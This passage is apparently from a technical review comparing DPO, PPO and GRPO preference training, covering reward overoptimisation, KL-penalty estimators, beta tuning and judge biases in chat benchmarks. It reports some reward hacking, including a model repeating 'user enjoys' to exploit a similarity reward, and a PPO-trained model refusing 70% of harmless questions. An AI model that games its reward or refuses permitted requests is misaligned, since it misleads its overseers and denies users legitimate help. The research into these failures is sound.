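In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the "gold" reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and then guided PPO. Their scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

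gain = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b. The KL divergence at which the whole gain has vanished is therefore e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

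DPO's win rates follow the same kind of curve. The 2024 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of beta. When beta was low enough to let the policy move far from the reference model, most runs were best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO, whose loss has a finite target, overoptimised less than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

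The DPO loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs were not useful for detecting problems during training, because neither had much relation to the win rate. PPO has a similar weakness, since its reward-model score keeps rising after quality has peaked.

The two studies can't show which method overoptimises sooner, because they used different models, tasks and judges. KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods, because in the PPO study, PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling (picking the highest-scoring of n responses) both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

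Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared PPO and DPO more directly in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They trained one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's to get a "preference vector". They made a harmlessness vector the same way and added both vectors to a base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, separate scoring models rated the PPO version above the DPO version for both helpfulness (2.5 against 2.0) and harmlessness (5.9 against 3.3). But the PPO version refused 70% of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version.

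This looks like overoptimisation of harmlessness, although adding vectors to a model is unusual and may exaggerate the effect. Without the vectors, the gap was smaller, but two existing PPO-based methods still refused more of the questions (19% and 21%) than two DPO-based methods (about 7%).

A model trained online can also learn to exploit a fixed reward formula. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to explain product recommendations, rewarding similarity to reference explanations. Within hundreds of steps, the model was writing "user enjoys" five times in each explanation, because the phrase was common in the references.

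### Sudden divergence in DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues made the abrupt divergences in their DPO runs less frequent by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser (unrelated to the epsilon in PPO's clipping). In simplified form, Adam changes each parameter by

learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + epsilon).

When epsilon is tiny, the size of a steady gradient has almost no effect on the size of the step. For example, with epsilon at 10⁻⁸, steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.000001 produce nearly equal steps. With epsilon at 10⁻⁴, the larger gradient still produces 99% of a full step, but the smaller one produces only 1%.

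Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a small epsilon turns near-zero gradients into noisy updates. DPO may be especially prone to this because its weight w shrinks the gradient as the policy learns to rank the pairs. A larger epsilon slows training, but developers can compensate with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

In mathematics, online DPO could also collapse into very short responses, with validation reward falling at the same time. This was more likely when training was faster or the reference model was fixed.

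### How much PPO depends on tuning

Xu and colleagues started from a standard PPO implementation with batches of 64 and added three changes in turn. They first added advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then made the batches larger, and finally let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The dialogue column gives the score from a separate reward model, and the others give the percentage of programming problems solved.

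| | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, 10 attempts | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Untuned PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
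| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

On introductory APPS problems, untuned PPO cut the starting model's score by more than half. Normalisation nearly restored the score, but PPO improved on the starting model only with the other two changes. Since Xu and colleagues always added the changes in the same order, the table doesn't show how much each would contribute alone.

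Tuning hardly mattered in dialogue, the only one of these tasks that uses preferences. Untuned PPO achieved 94% of the final improvement there. PPO may have been so fragile on the programming tasks because they rewarded only programs that passed every test, or because they used a larger model. The study supports PPO's reputation for being hard to tune, but mainly on difficult tasks with verifiable rewards.

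### Biases in GRPO's updates

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response has the same score. Online DPO has the same problem when each pair must contain one right and one wrong answer, since such a group yields no pair. In one of Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs, about half the math problems in each batch were unusable for this reason.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two further biases in the original GRPO formula. One comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token is weighted by −0.01 in the short answer but only −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Among correct answers, short ones get more reinforcement per token than long ones.

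This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, wrote longer and longer responses during training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a matching pattern with a related training method, where models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones.

Several open-source PPO programs also divide by length, so the length bias isn't unique to GRPO. Its effect on accuracy is less clear than its effect on length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones, and the performance trends stayed the same after the bias was removed. Lanchantin and colleagues left out the division because it can bias training and is not in the original PPO loss. They also found GRPO training less stable when they included the division.

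The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both divisions, has updates proportional to p(1 − p). Compared with a prompt the policy solves half the time, one it solves 10% of the time gets an update 60% as large under GRPO and 36% as large under Dr. GRPO.

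This bias may not be harmful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with realistic difficulties, using one adjustable number for each prompt in place of a language model. Very easy and very hard prompts accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's total update, compared with 14.3% of Dr. GRPO's. By the end, GRPO had raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, argue the opposite, that GRPO gives hard prompts too little weight. But no fixed weighting they tried was best. More weight on hard prompts helped most on AIME 2025, while more weight on easy prompts was slightly better on easier tests. Easy prompts were also more useful early in training, and hard ones later.

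### When the policy stops exploring

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is 0.69 when a policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99%. As entropy falls, the responses to a prompt become more alike, so more groups have identical scores and the policy has less to learn from.

When Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on mathematics, entropy fell sharply under GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, so the cause is not specific to GRPO's loss. They saw no such fall under offline DPO, but they measured entropy on the stored responses, which would not show whether the policy's own outputs had become less varied. Entropy fell less in the instruction-following runs, where a reward model gave graded scores. In mathematics, adding a reward for high entropy to DPO did not keep entropy stable throughout training.

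Lower entropy can improve a model's typical answer while reducing the range of problems it can solve. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, it solved more problems than the starting model on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved fewer on two of three tests. Xu and colleagues' untuned PPO showed a similar pattern on CodeContests, where it did better than the starting model with ten attempts but worse with 1,000.

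Yu and colleagues then changed how much correct answers counted relative to wrong ones. Entropy fell fastest when they multiplied the advantages of correct answers by ten. When they divided those advantages by ten, entropy rose and the model kept up with the untrained one even at 256 attempts, but training could collapse later.

### How much do results vary between seeds?

Liang and colleagues trained the models behind their preference vectors with three random seeds. They measured how similar the parameter changes were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

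| Change in parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Towards helpful | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Towards unhelpful | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Helpful minus unhelpful | 0.999 | 0.257 |
| Towards harmless | 0.998 | 0.896 |
| Towards harmful | 0.998 | 0.877 |
| Harmless minus harmful | 0.999 | 0.208 |

DPO changed the parameters in almost the same way in every run. PPO's changes were also fairly similar across runs, but the similarity was low after Liang and colleagues subtracted one run's changes from another's. This is possible only if PPO moved the parameters in much the same direction whether it was training for helpfulness or against it, so that subtraction cancelled the shared part and left mostly the variation between seeds.

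Ordinary PPO training does not subtract models, so 0.87 to 0.93 is the fairer measure of its consistency. These figures still measure parameters rather than quality, and models with different parameters can behave alike. The test also covers only one model and one dataset.

Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani measured quality with a text-similarity score, using five seeds. DPO averaged 0.475, GRPO 0.470 and PPO 0.458. DPO had the lowest standard deviation, 0.0006, and no method's exceeded 0.003. But their policies had only about a million parameters and picked one of up to 40 stored explanations instead of generating text, so the experiment leaves out the variation that comes from sampling long responses during training.

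### Stability in each of the four senses

It is unclear which of DPO, PPO and GRPO is least prone to sudden collapse, because nobody has counted how often equally well-tuned runs of each collapse. Offline DPO has also failed severely, including the 0% result on CodeContests, and developers have found fixes for many of the failures under each method.

Offline DPO probably varies least between seeds. Both studies support this, and a plausible reason is that training on stored pairs does not depend on which responses the policy samples. The evidence is too narrow to show how much this affects the quality of a large language model.

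DPO is easier to tune than PPO because it has fewer settings and each trial takes little compute. It is still sensitive to its settings, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found a wide range of best betas. PPO seems hardest to tune on programming, though not on dialogue. There is too little evidence on GRPO with preference rewards to compare it with the other two.

None of the methods reliably resists overoptimisation. PPO's high refusal rates count against it, but they come from a single study of safety training. Among the offline losses, IPO has the strongest supporting evidence. Under both DPO and PPO, training statistics can keep improving while quality falls, so developers need to test checkpoints during the run with a judge not used in training.

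## What does the KL penalty to the reference model do?

The KL penalty determines how far the policy moves in response to a difference in reward. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference model gives each response 50% and the rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy depends only on beta.

| Beta | Response with reward 1 | Response with reward 0 | KL divergence from the reference model |
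|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.69 |

If the rewards are right, the only drawback of a low beta here is less variety. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, the better one still has a 26.9% probability when beta is 1, but only 0.005% when beta is 0.1. The right beta therefore depends on how much developers can trust the reward.

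The penalty is beta times the KL divergence from the reference model, so one unit of reward offsets a divergence of 1/beta, which is 10 when beta is 0.1 and 1,000 when beta is 0.001.

### Where each method applies the penalty

PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. In the version that Ivison and colleagues used, each token's reward is −beta × (its log-probability under the policy − its log-probability under the reference model), and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. With beta at 0.05, a token that is 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets a penalty of 0.05, while a token that is less likely under the policy gets a small bonus. A token's advantage counts all the rewards from that point on, so PPO also discourages an early word that leads to unusual text later.

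GRPO usually adds a per-token estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. This penalty adjusts each token's probability without accounting for the token's effect on later tokens. PPO and GRPO both compute the penalty on responses generated during training, so it reflects drift in what the policy currently writes.

DPO has no separate KL penalty. Its loss multiplies the log-ratios of the two stored responses by beta, so a lower beta requires a larger change to reach the same predicted preference. To predict that the chosen response wins 73% of the time, the difference between the log-ratios must reach 10 when beta is 0.1 and 100 when beta is 0.01. The loss does not measure drift on other responses. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO's KL constraint as holding at the optimum but not restraining the policy before it gets there. With poor data coverage, the constraint may not hold at the end of training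 either, which is why Song and colleagues added a penalty on fresh responses.

Clipping in PPO and GRPO does not replace the KL penalty, because many small updates, each within the clipping limits, can still move the policy far from the reference model.

### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so developers estimate it from sampled responses. The three common formulas, usually called k1, k2 and k3, all use the log-ratio s from the DPO loss. GRPO normally uses k3.

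The table applies them to the policy from the first example, which gives the two responses probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. Its true KL divergence from the reference model is 0.33. The gradient is the rate at which the penalty grows with the log-odds of the better response, and its true value is 0.21. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
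| Formula | s | s²/2 | e^(−s) − 1 + s |
| Value for the better response | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Value for the worse response | −1.43 | 1.03 | 1.76 |
| Average value | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Average gradient when added to the loss | 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average gradient when subtracted from the reward | 0.21 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

k1 and k3 both give the right KL value on average, and k3 varies less from one response to the next. But k3 gives the wrong gradient whether it is used in the reward or in the loss. k2 gives the right gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is wrong.

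A change in the policy affects the KL divergence by altering both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating a KL estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the second. With k1, the first effect averages to zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without, on average, pulling the policy toward the reference model.

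Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source programs and the published pseudocode for GRPO put KL estimates directly in the loss. They showed that putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. This changes the best policy, which in the two-response example chooses the better response with probability 70.7%, 80.9% and 95.2% at betas of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, instead of 73.1%, 88.1% and 99.995%.

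The error matters little while the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal there. When Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at the same KL divergence as using a correct gradient. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The two models started far apart, and k3 made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens made training even faster.

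In a follow-up paper, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the choice in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using RLOO and four values of beta from 0.05 to 1.

| | Added to the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Often unstable | Stable |
| k3 | Stable | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |

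The collapse is consistent with the negative gradient in the earlier table. Subtracting k3 from the reward penalises the policy most for responses that have become rarer. This makes them rarer still and pushes the policy away from the reference model.

Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. With Qwen and a beta of 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Some of this lead may come from a weaker pull toward the reference model. The same beta can pull harder with k3 in the loss (0.38 against 0.21 in the example), and Shah and colleagues found that lower betas gave higher scores in both settings.

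*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3's exponential term also magnified instabilities when training diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. Training with k2 was smooth.

PPO usually puts the k1 estimator of the KL penalty in the reward, and GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss. Comparing them at their default settings with the same beta therefore varies the penalty as well as the algorithm.

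### Is the KL divergence too forgiving?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even a correctly computed KL penalty is too weak for offline training, because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Responses that the reference model rarely produces can grow in probability by the largest factor, and a reward model is least reliable on those responses.

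Their remedy adds the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (policy(y)/reference(y) − 1)² over the reference model's responses and grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above every other response. With beta at 0.1, the best policies are as follows.

| Penalty | Probability of the overrated response |
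|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18% |
| KL divergence with the models swapped, as with k3 in the loss | 90% |
| KL plus chi-squared divergence | 0.009% |

The swapped version does worst because it penalises the policy for no longer writing what the reference model writes, but hardly penalises it for writing something new. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty lets a response become up to about e^(R/beta) times as likely as under the reference model, and the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/beta. With R at 1 and beta at 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

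The resulting method, χPO, changes DPO only slightly. It replaces s(y) in the loss with s(y) + policy(y)/reference(y) and clips the difference between the two responses' values. In the example pair used to explain DPO, the first move lowers this loss to 0.26, compared with 0.47 under DPO, so moving the policy further can reduce the loss by less.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most about

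constant × √(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n),

where n is the number of preference pairs and C measures how well the data covers the comparison policy. C is the average of policy(y)/reference(y) over that policy's own responses. It is 1.6 for the policy that gives two equally likely responses 88.1% and 11.9%, and 100,000 for a policy that always gives the one-in-100,000 response. χPO is thus guaranteed to compete with every policy that the data covers well. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy instead. Adding an imitation term to DPO, a common remedy for falling probabilities, does not secure the stronger guarantee without assumptions that language models don't meet.

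The bound is loose in practice because its constant includes e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards range up to 5. The ideal beta also depends on the C of a policy that nobody knows in advance. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind for general preferences, which may be cyclical. Their experiments compared χPO with DPO only on summarising Reddit posts, a fairly easy task, so the case for χPO is mainly theoretical. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to corrupted and privacy-protected labels by replacing the log loss with a squared one.

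The extra caution is a drawback if the one-in-100,000 response really is the best, because χPO would still limit its probability to 0.009%. That caution is a sensible default when no new labels are coming, but it suits online training less well, because fresh responses help most when good ones start out rare.

### Choosing beta

Ivison and colleagues tried PPO with betas between 0.01 and 0.05 and two reward models trained on the same UltraFeedback labels. With the 13B reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta fell. The 70B reward model still worked at lower betas and did better with a smaller beta than the 13B model did, so they used 0.0325 for the 70B model and 0.05 for the 13B. This is what we would expect from the opening example, since a more accurate reward model can safely have more influence.

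No single beta was best on every benchmark. The lowest beta gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but reduced accuracy on GSM8K's math problems. Ivison and colleagues attribute the high win rate to the fact that GPT-4 both supplied the preferences behind the reward models and judges AlpacaEval 2.

For DPO they tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and 0.01 worked best. More recent results show how much a poor choice can hurt performance. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback from five starting values. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the fine-tuned starting model scored 6.8%.

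| Starting beta | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 |

At 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, DPO achieved only 15% of the improvement it made at 0.01.

LSC-DPO changes beta during training. DPO's weight w shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pairs, and LSC-DPO tries to hold it near a target. If m is the average difference between the log-ratios in a batch, each step sets

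new beta = beta × e^(−eta × (beta × m − target)),

where eta controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.4, w for an average pair stays near 0.40. When m is 40, beta settles at 0.01, and when m reaches 80 it settles at 0.005. The rule therefore loosens the tie to the reference model as the policy moves away from it. It is a way of learning more from the pairs, and it offers no extra protection against drift.

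The feedback seems to matter more than simply changing beta. Three schedules fixed in advance scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, and two earlier adaptive methods, β-DPO and ε-DPO, scored 16.6% and 19.6%. On Qwen3-8B, LSC-DPO scored 22.1% and DPO scored 17.2%. But every method in the Llama test did best with the lowest starting beta, so ordinary DPO might have improved with a beta below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more widely and found best values as low as 0.003.

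Qu and colleagues also made win rates depend less on the starting value of beta. A run that starts with a high beta loses learning signal early, so they raised the target for w later to compensate. This narrowed the range of win rates across the four higher starting values from 4.4 points to 1.8.

### When the reference model moves or disappears

Some developers replace the reference model during training with a more recent copy of the policy, which weakens the penalty in a predictable way. In the two-response example with beta at 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 73.1%. If that policy becomes the new reference model and training starts again, the next optimum is 88.1%, the same as with the original reference model and a beta of 0.5. After ten rounds it is 99.995%, the same as with a beta of 0.1. The penalty keeps each round's policy close to the previous one but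 doesn't limit the total distance from the original reference model.

Trust-region DPO, a method from 2024, updates the reference model during training, either by blending in a little of the policy at each step or by replacing it with the policy at intervals. This is meant to reduce overoptimisation, even though it removes a lasting limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. It may help because resetting the log-ratios stops the loss from rewarding ever larger departures from an old model, including ones that make both the preferred and rejected responses less likely. Xu and colleagues also improved PPO by letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

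A fixed reference model can also cause problems. In mathematics runs with one, Lanchantin and colleagues saw online DPO collapse into very short responses. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, and response lengths fell into two clusters, one very short and one very long. The researchers suspect that these clusters made it easy for training to shift towards the short answers. In stable runs, which refreshed the reference model together with the model that generated the responses, length grew gradually.

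In fully online DPO, that means refreshing the reference model before every update. All the log-ratios are then zero, w is 0.5 for every pair, and beta only scales the gradient. Nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the more stable version of online DPO had no lasting KL penalty. This may be specific to mathematics, because the instruction-following runs kept a fixed reference model without collapsing.

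SimPO and ORPO remove the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give one reason: log-ratios are unreliable for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. SimPO relies instead on its target margin, beyond which a pair carries less weight, and ORPO relies on its imitation term. Neither measures distance from the starting model, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit drift.

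Qu and colleagues found that SimPO, which uses no reference model, scored about the same as DPO (19.7% against 19.2% on Llama, and 16.8% against 17.2% on Qwen). A reference model is therefore not essential in a short offline run. ORPO, which also uses none, scored only 6.4% and 9.4%, close to the fine-tuned models it was meant to improve, although it matched DPO in the more carefully tuned runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

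### Why GRPO often runs without a penalty

Many recipes for training with verifiable rewards, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, set beta to zero. The main reason for a penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and this mostly disappears when a program checks the answers. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct however unusual the working. Learning to reason at length may also require the policy to move far from the reference model, which the penalty discourages. Shah and colleagues got better results with lower betas, which fits this argument. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to keep a reference model in memory or run it on every response.

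With verifiable rewards, the policy can still settle on a few answers, and the small KL penalties in common use do little to prevent this. In Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs on mathematics, entropy fell sharply despite a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001.

A penalty can still help with verifiable rewards when the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics using responses from a version well behind the current policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, but with a beta of 0.005, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss made it stable.

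The argument for dropping the penalty does not apply to learned reward models, because it depends on the reward staying accurate however the policy changes. Ivison and colleagues' results with the 13B reward model show what can happen when it doesn't, although they used PPO and never set beta to zero. A weak penalty is safer with a large, accurate reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a beta of 0.001 for GRPO with a learned reward model, and their policy improved greatly on both chat benchmarks. But the reward model was biased towards long responses, so they had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

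## How far does the verdict depend on the benchmark?

The ranking of DPO, PPO and GRPO can reverse from one benchmark to another, and even on the same benchmark when a different model judges the responses. Many of the comparisons so far rely on chat benchmarks, where a language model decides which response is better. Like the reward model of Lanchantin and colleagues, these judges tend to favour long responses, so a training method can gain points by changing a model's style.

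### How the chat benchmarks work

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge such as GPT-4 usually grades each response on its own, out of 10. This requires few calls to the judge, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift when the judge changes.

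AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, and the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if both models wrote responses of the same length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

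P(tested model wins) = sigmoid(model term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The model term measures general quality against the baseline, the instruction term adjusts for prompts that are easier or harder for the baseline, and c measures how much the judge rewards this model's extra length. The tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. The corrected score sets the length term to zero and averages the chance of winning over the instructions. For example, if the model term is −0.5, c is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula gives a 53% chance of winning with the length term and 38% without it.

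Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. After GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, they kept 500 difficult ones from 250 topics. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's response with a fixed baseline's on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

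| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, with two turns each | 805 | 500 |
| Judge's task | Grade one response | Compare with GPT-4 Turbo | Compare with an early GPT-4, in both orders |
| Pairs of leading models with clearly different scores | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

The last row gives the share of pairs among 20 leading models in April 2024 whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so it is a poor tool for comparing training methods that start from the same model.

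In tests with checkable answers, a program checks whether the response is right. For GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues compared the last number in the response with the correct answer. On IFEval, they counted a response as correct only if it met every constraint in the prompt, such as writing more than 400 words. Scores on these tests don't depend on a judge's taste, but the tests cover only what a program can check, and a model may lose points for its answer format. Some tests fall between checkable and judged ones, such as the truthfulness tests, which were scored by two trained classifiers and on which PPO did worst against DPO.

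### Opposite rankings in the same study

Lanchantin and colleagues judged the same trained models on Arena-Hard with two versions of GPT-4. Online DPO beat GRPO 60.1 to 55.0 when GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version) was the judge, but GRPO beat online DPO 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was. The 95% intervals do not overlap in either case, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal. The reversal also appears if the paper's column headings are read as printed. Switching to GPT-4o lowered online DPO's score by almost 10 points and GRPO's by less than one. The paper does not explain why.

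Changing the benchmark can also reverse a ranking, even with the same judge. After online DPO on chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5. On Arena-Hard, the larger model led by 56.4 to 50.4. It also led on MATH-500, which has checkable answers, by 67.2% to 35.0%. The chat training had nearly doubled the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered its MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

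Bhaskar and colleagues report the most complete reversal in how the algorithms rank. The table averages their results over eight comparisons, covering four fine-tuned starting models, each with and without written reasoning. The chat score combines three judged benchmarks, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| | Chat | MATH-500 | IFEval | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.7 | 42.7 | 60.1 | 8.6 |
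| DPO | 23.8 | 46.4 | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| PPO | 31.2 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 7.8 |

GRPO scored highest in chat and mathematics and lowest on IFEval and the ZebraLogic puzzles, while DPO ranked last in the first two and first in the others. The differences on ZebraLogic are small, but GRPO lowered the IFEval score by 10 points. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response follows an instruction such as "do not use commas". If so, the method that raised the reward most would also be at the greatest risk of losing skills that the reward doesn't measure. Based on these results, a developer could reasonably choose DPO for exact instruction-following and GRPO for a general chatbot.

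The ranking can also depend on when training stops. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes through the prompts instead of one, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, peaked after half a pass and then fell. Its score on GSM8K, a set of math problems, peaked after one pass and then fell. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed. A team that chose its checkpoint by AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore have kept training while the model got worse at math and following instructions.

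### What judges reward besides quality

Dubois and colleagues tested how much length alone could change a score by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose length-controlled rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a detailed response can be more useful.

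Preference-trained models were among those whose scores fell most after the length correction. A Mistral model trained with DPO, using the best of 16 responses, had scored 34.9% to Claude 3 Opus's 29.0%, with responses almost twice as long. After the correction, Claude led by 40.4% to 30.0%. A Mistral model trained with KTO also fell eight places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

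Developers can still influence length-controlled win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested one DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model, changing only the length limits in its instructions. The model's win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, a larger gap than many reported between training methods.

Judges also have biases unrelated to length. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar responses in both orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time, and otherwise it usually favoured the first response. AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order and Arena-Hard uses both orders, so this bias should mostly cancel out. Mistakes about whether an answer is correct are harder to remove. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on problems it could solve itself. Giving it a reference solution reduced the failures to three.

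GPT-4o is not a reliable judge of difficult responses either. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests how well models choose between two responses. With Arena-Hard's judging prompt, GPT-4o scored between 51% and 75% on different parts of the test, where guessing would give about 50%.

### Have newer judges solved the problem?

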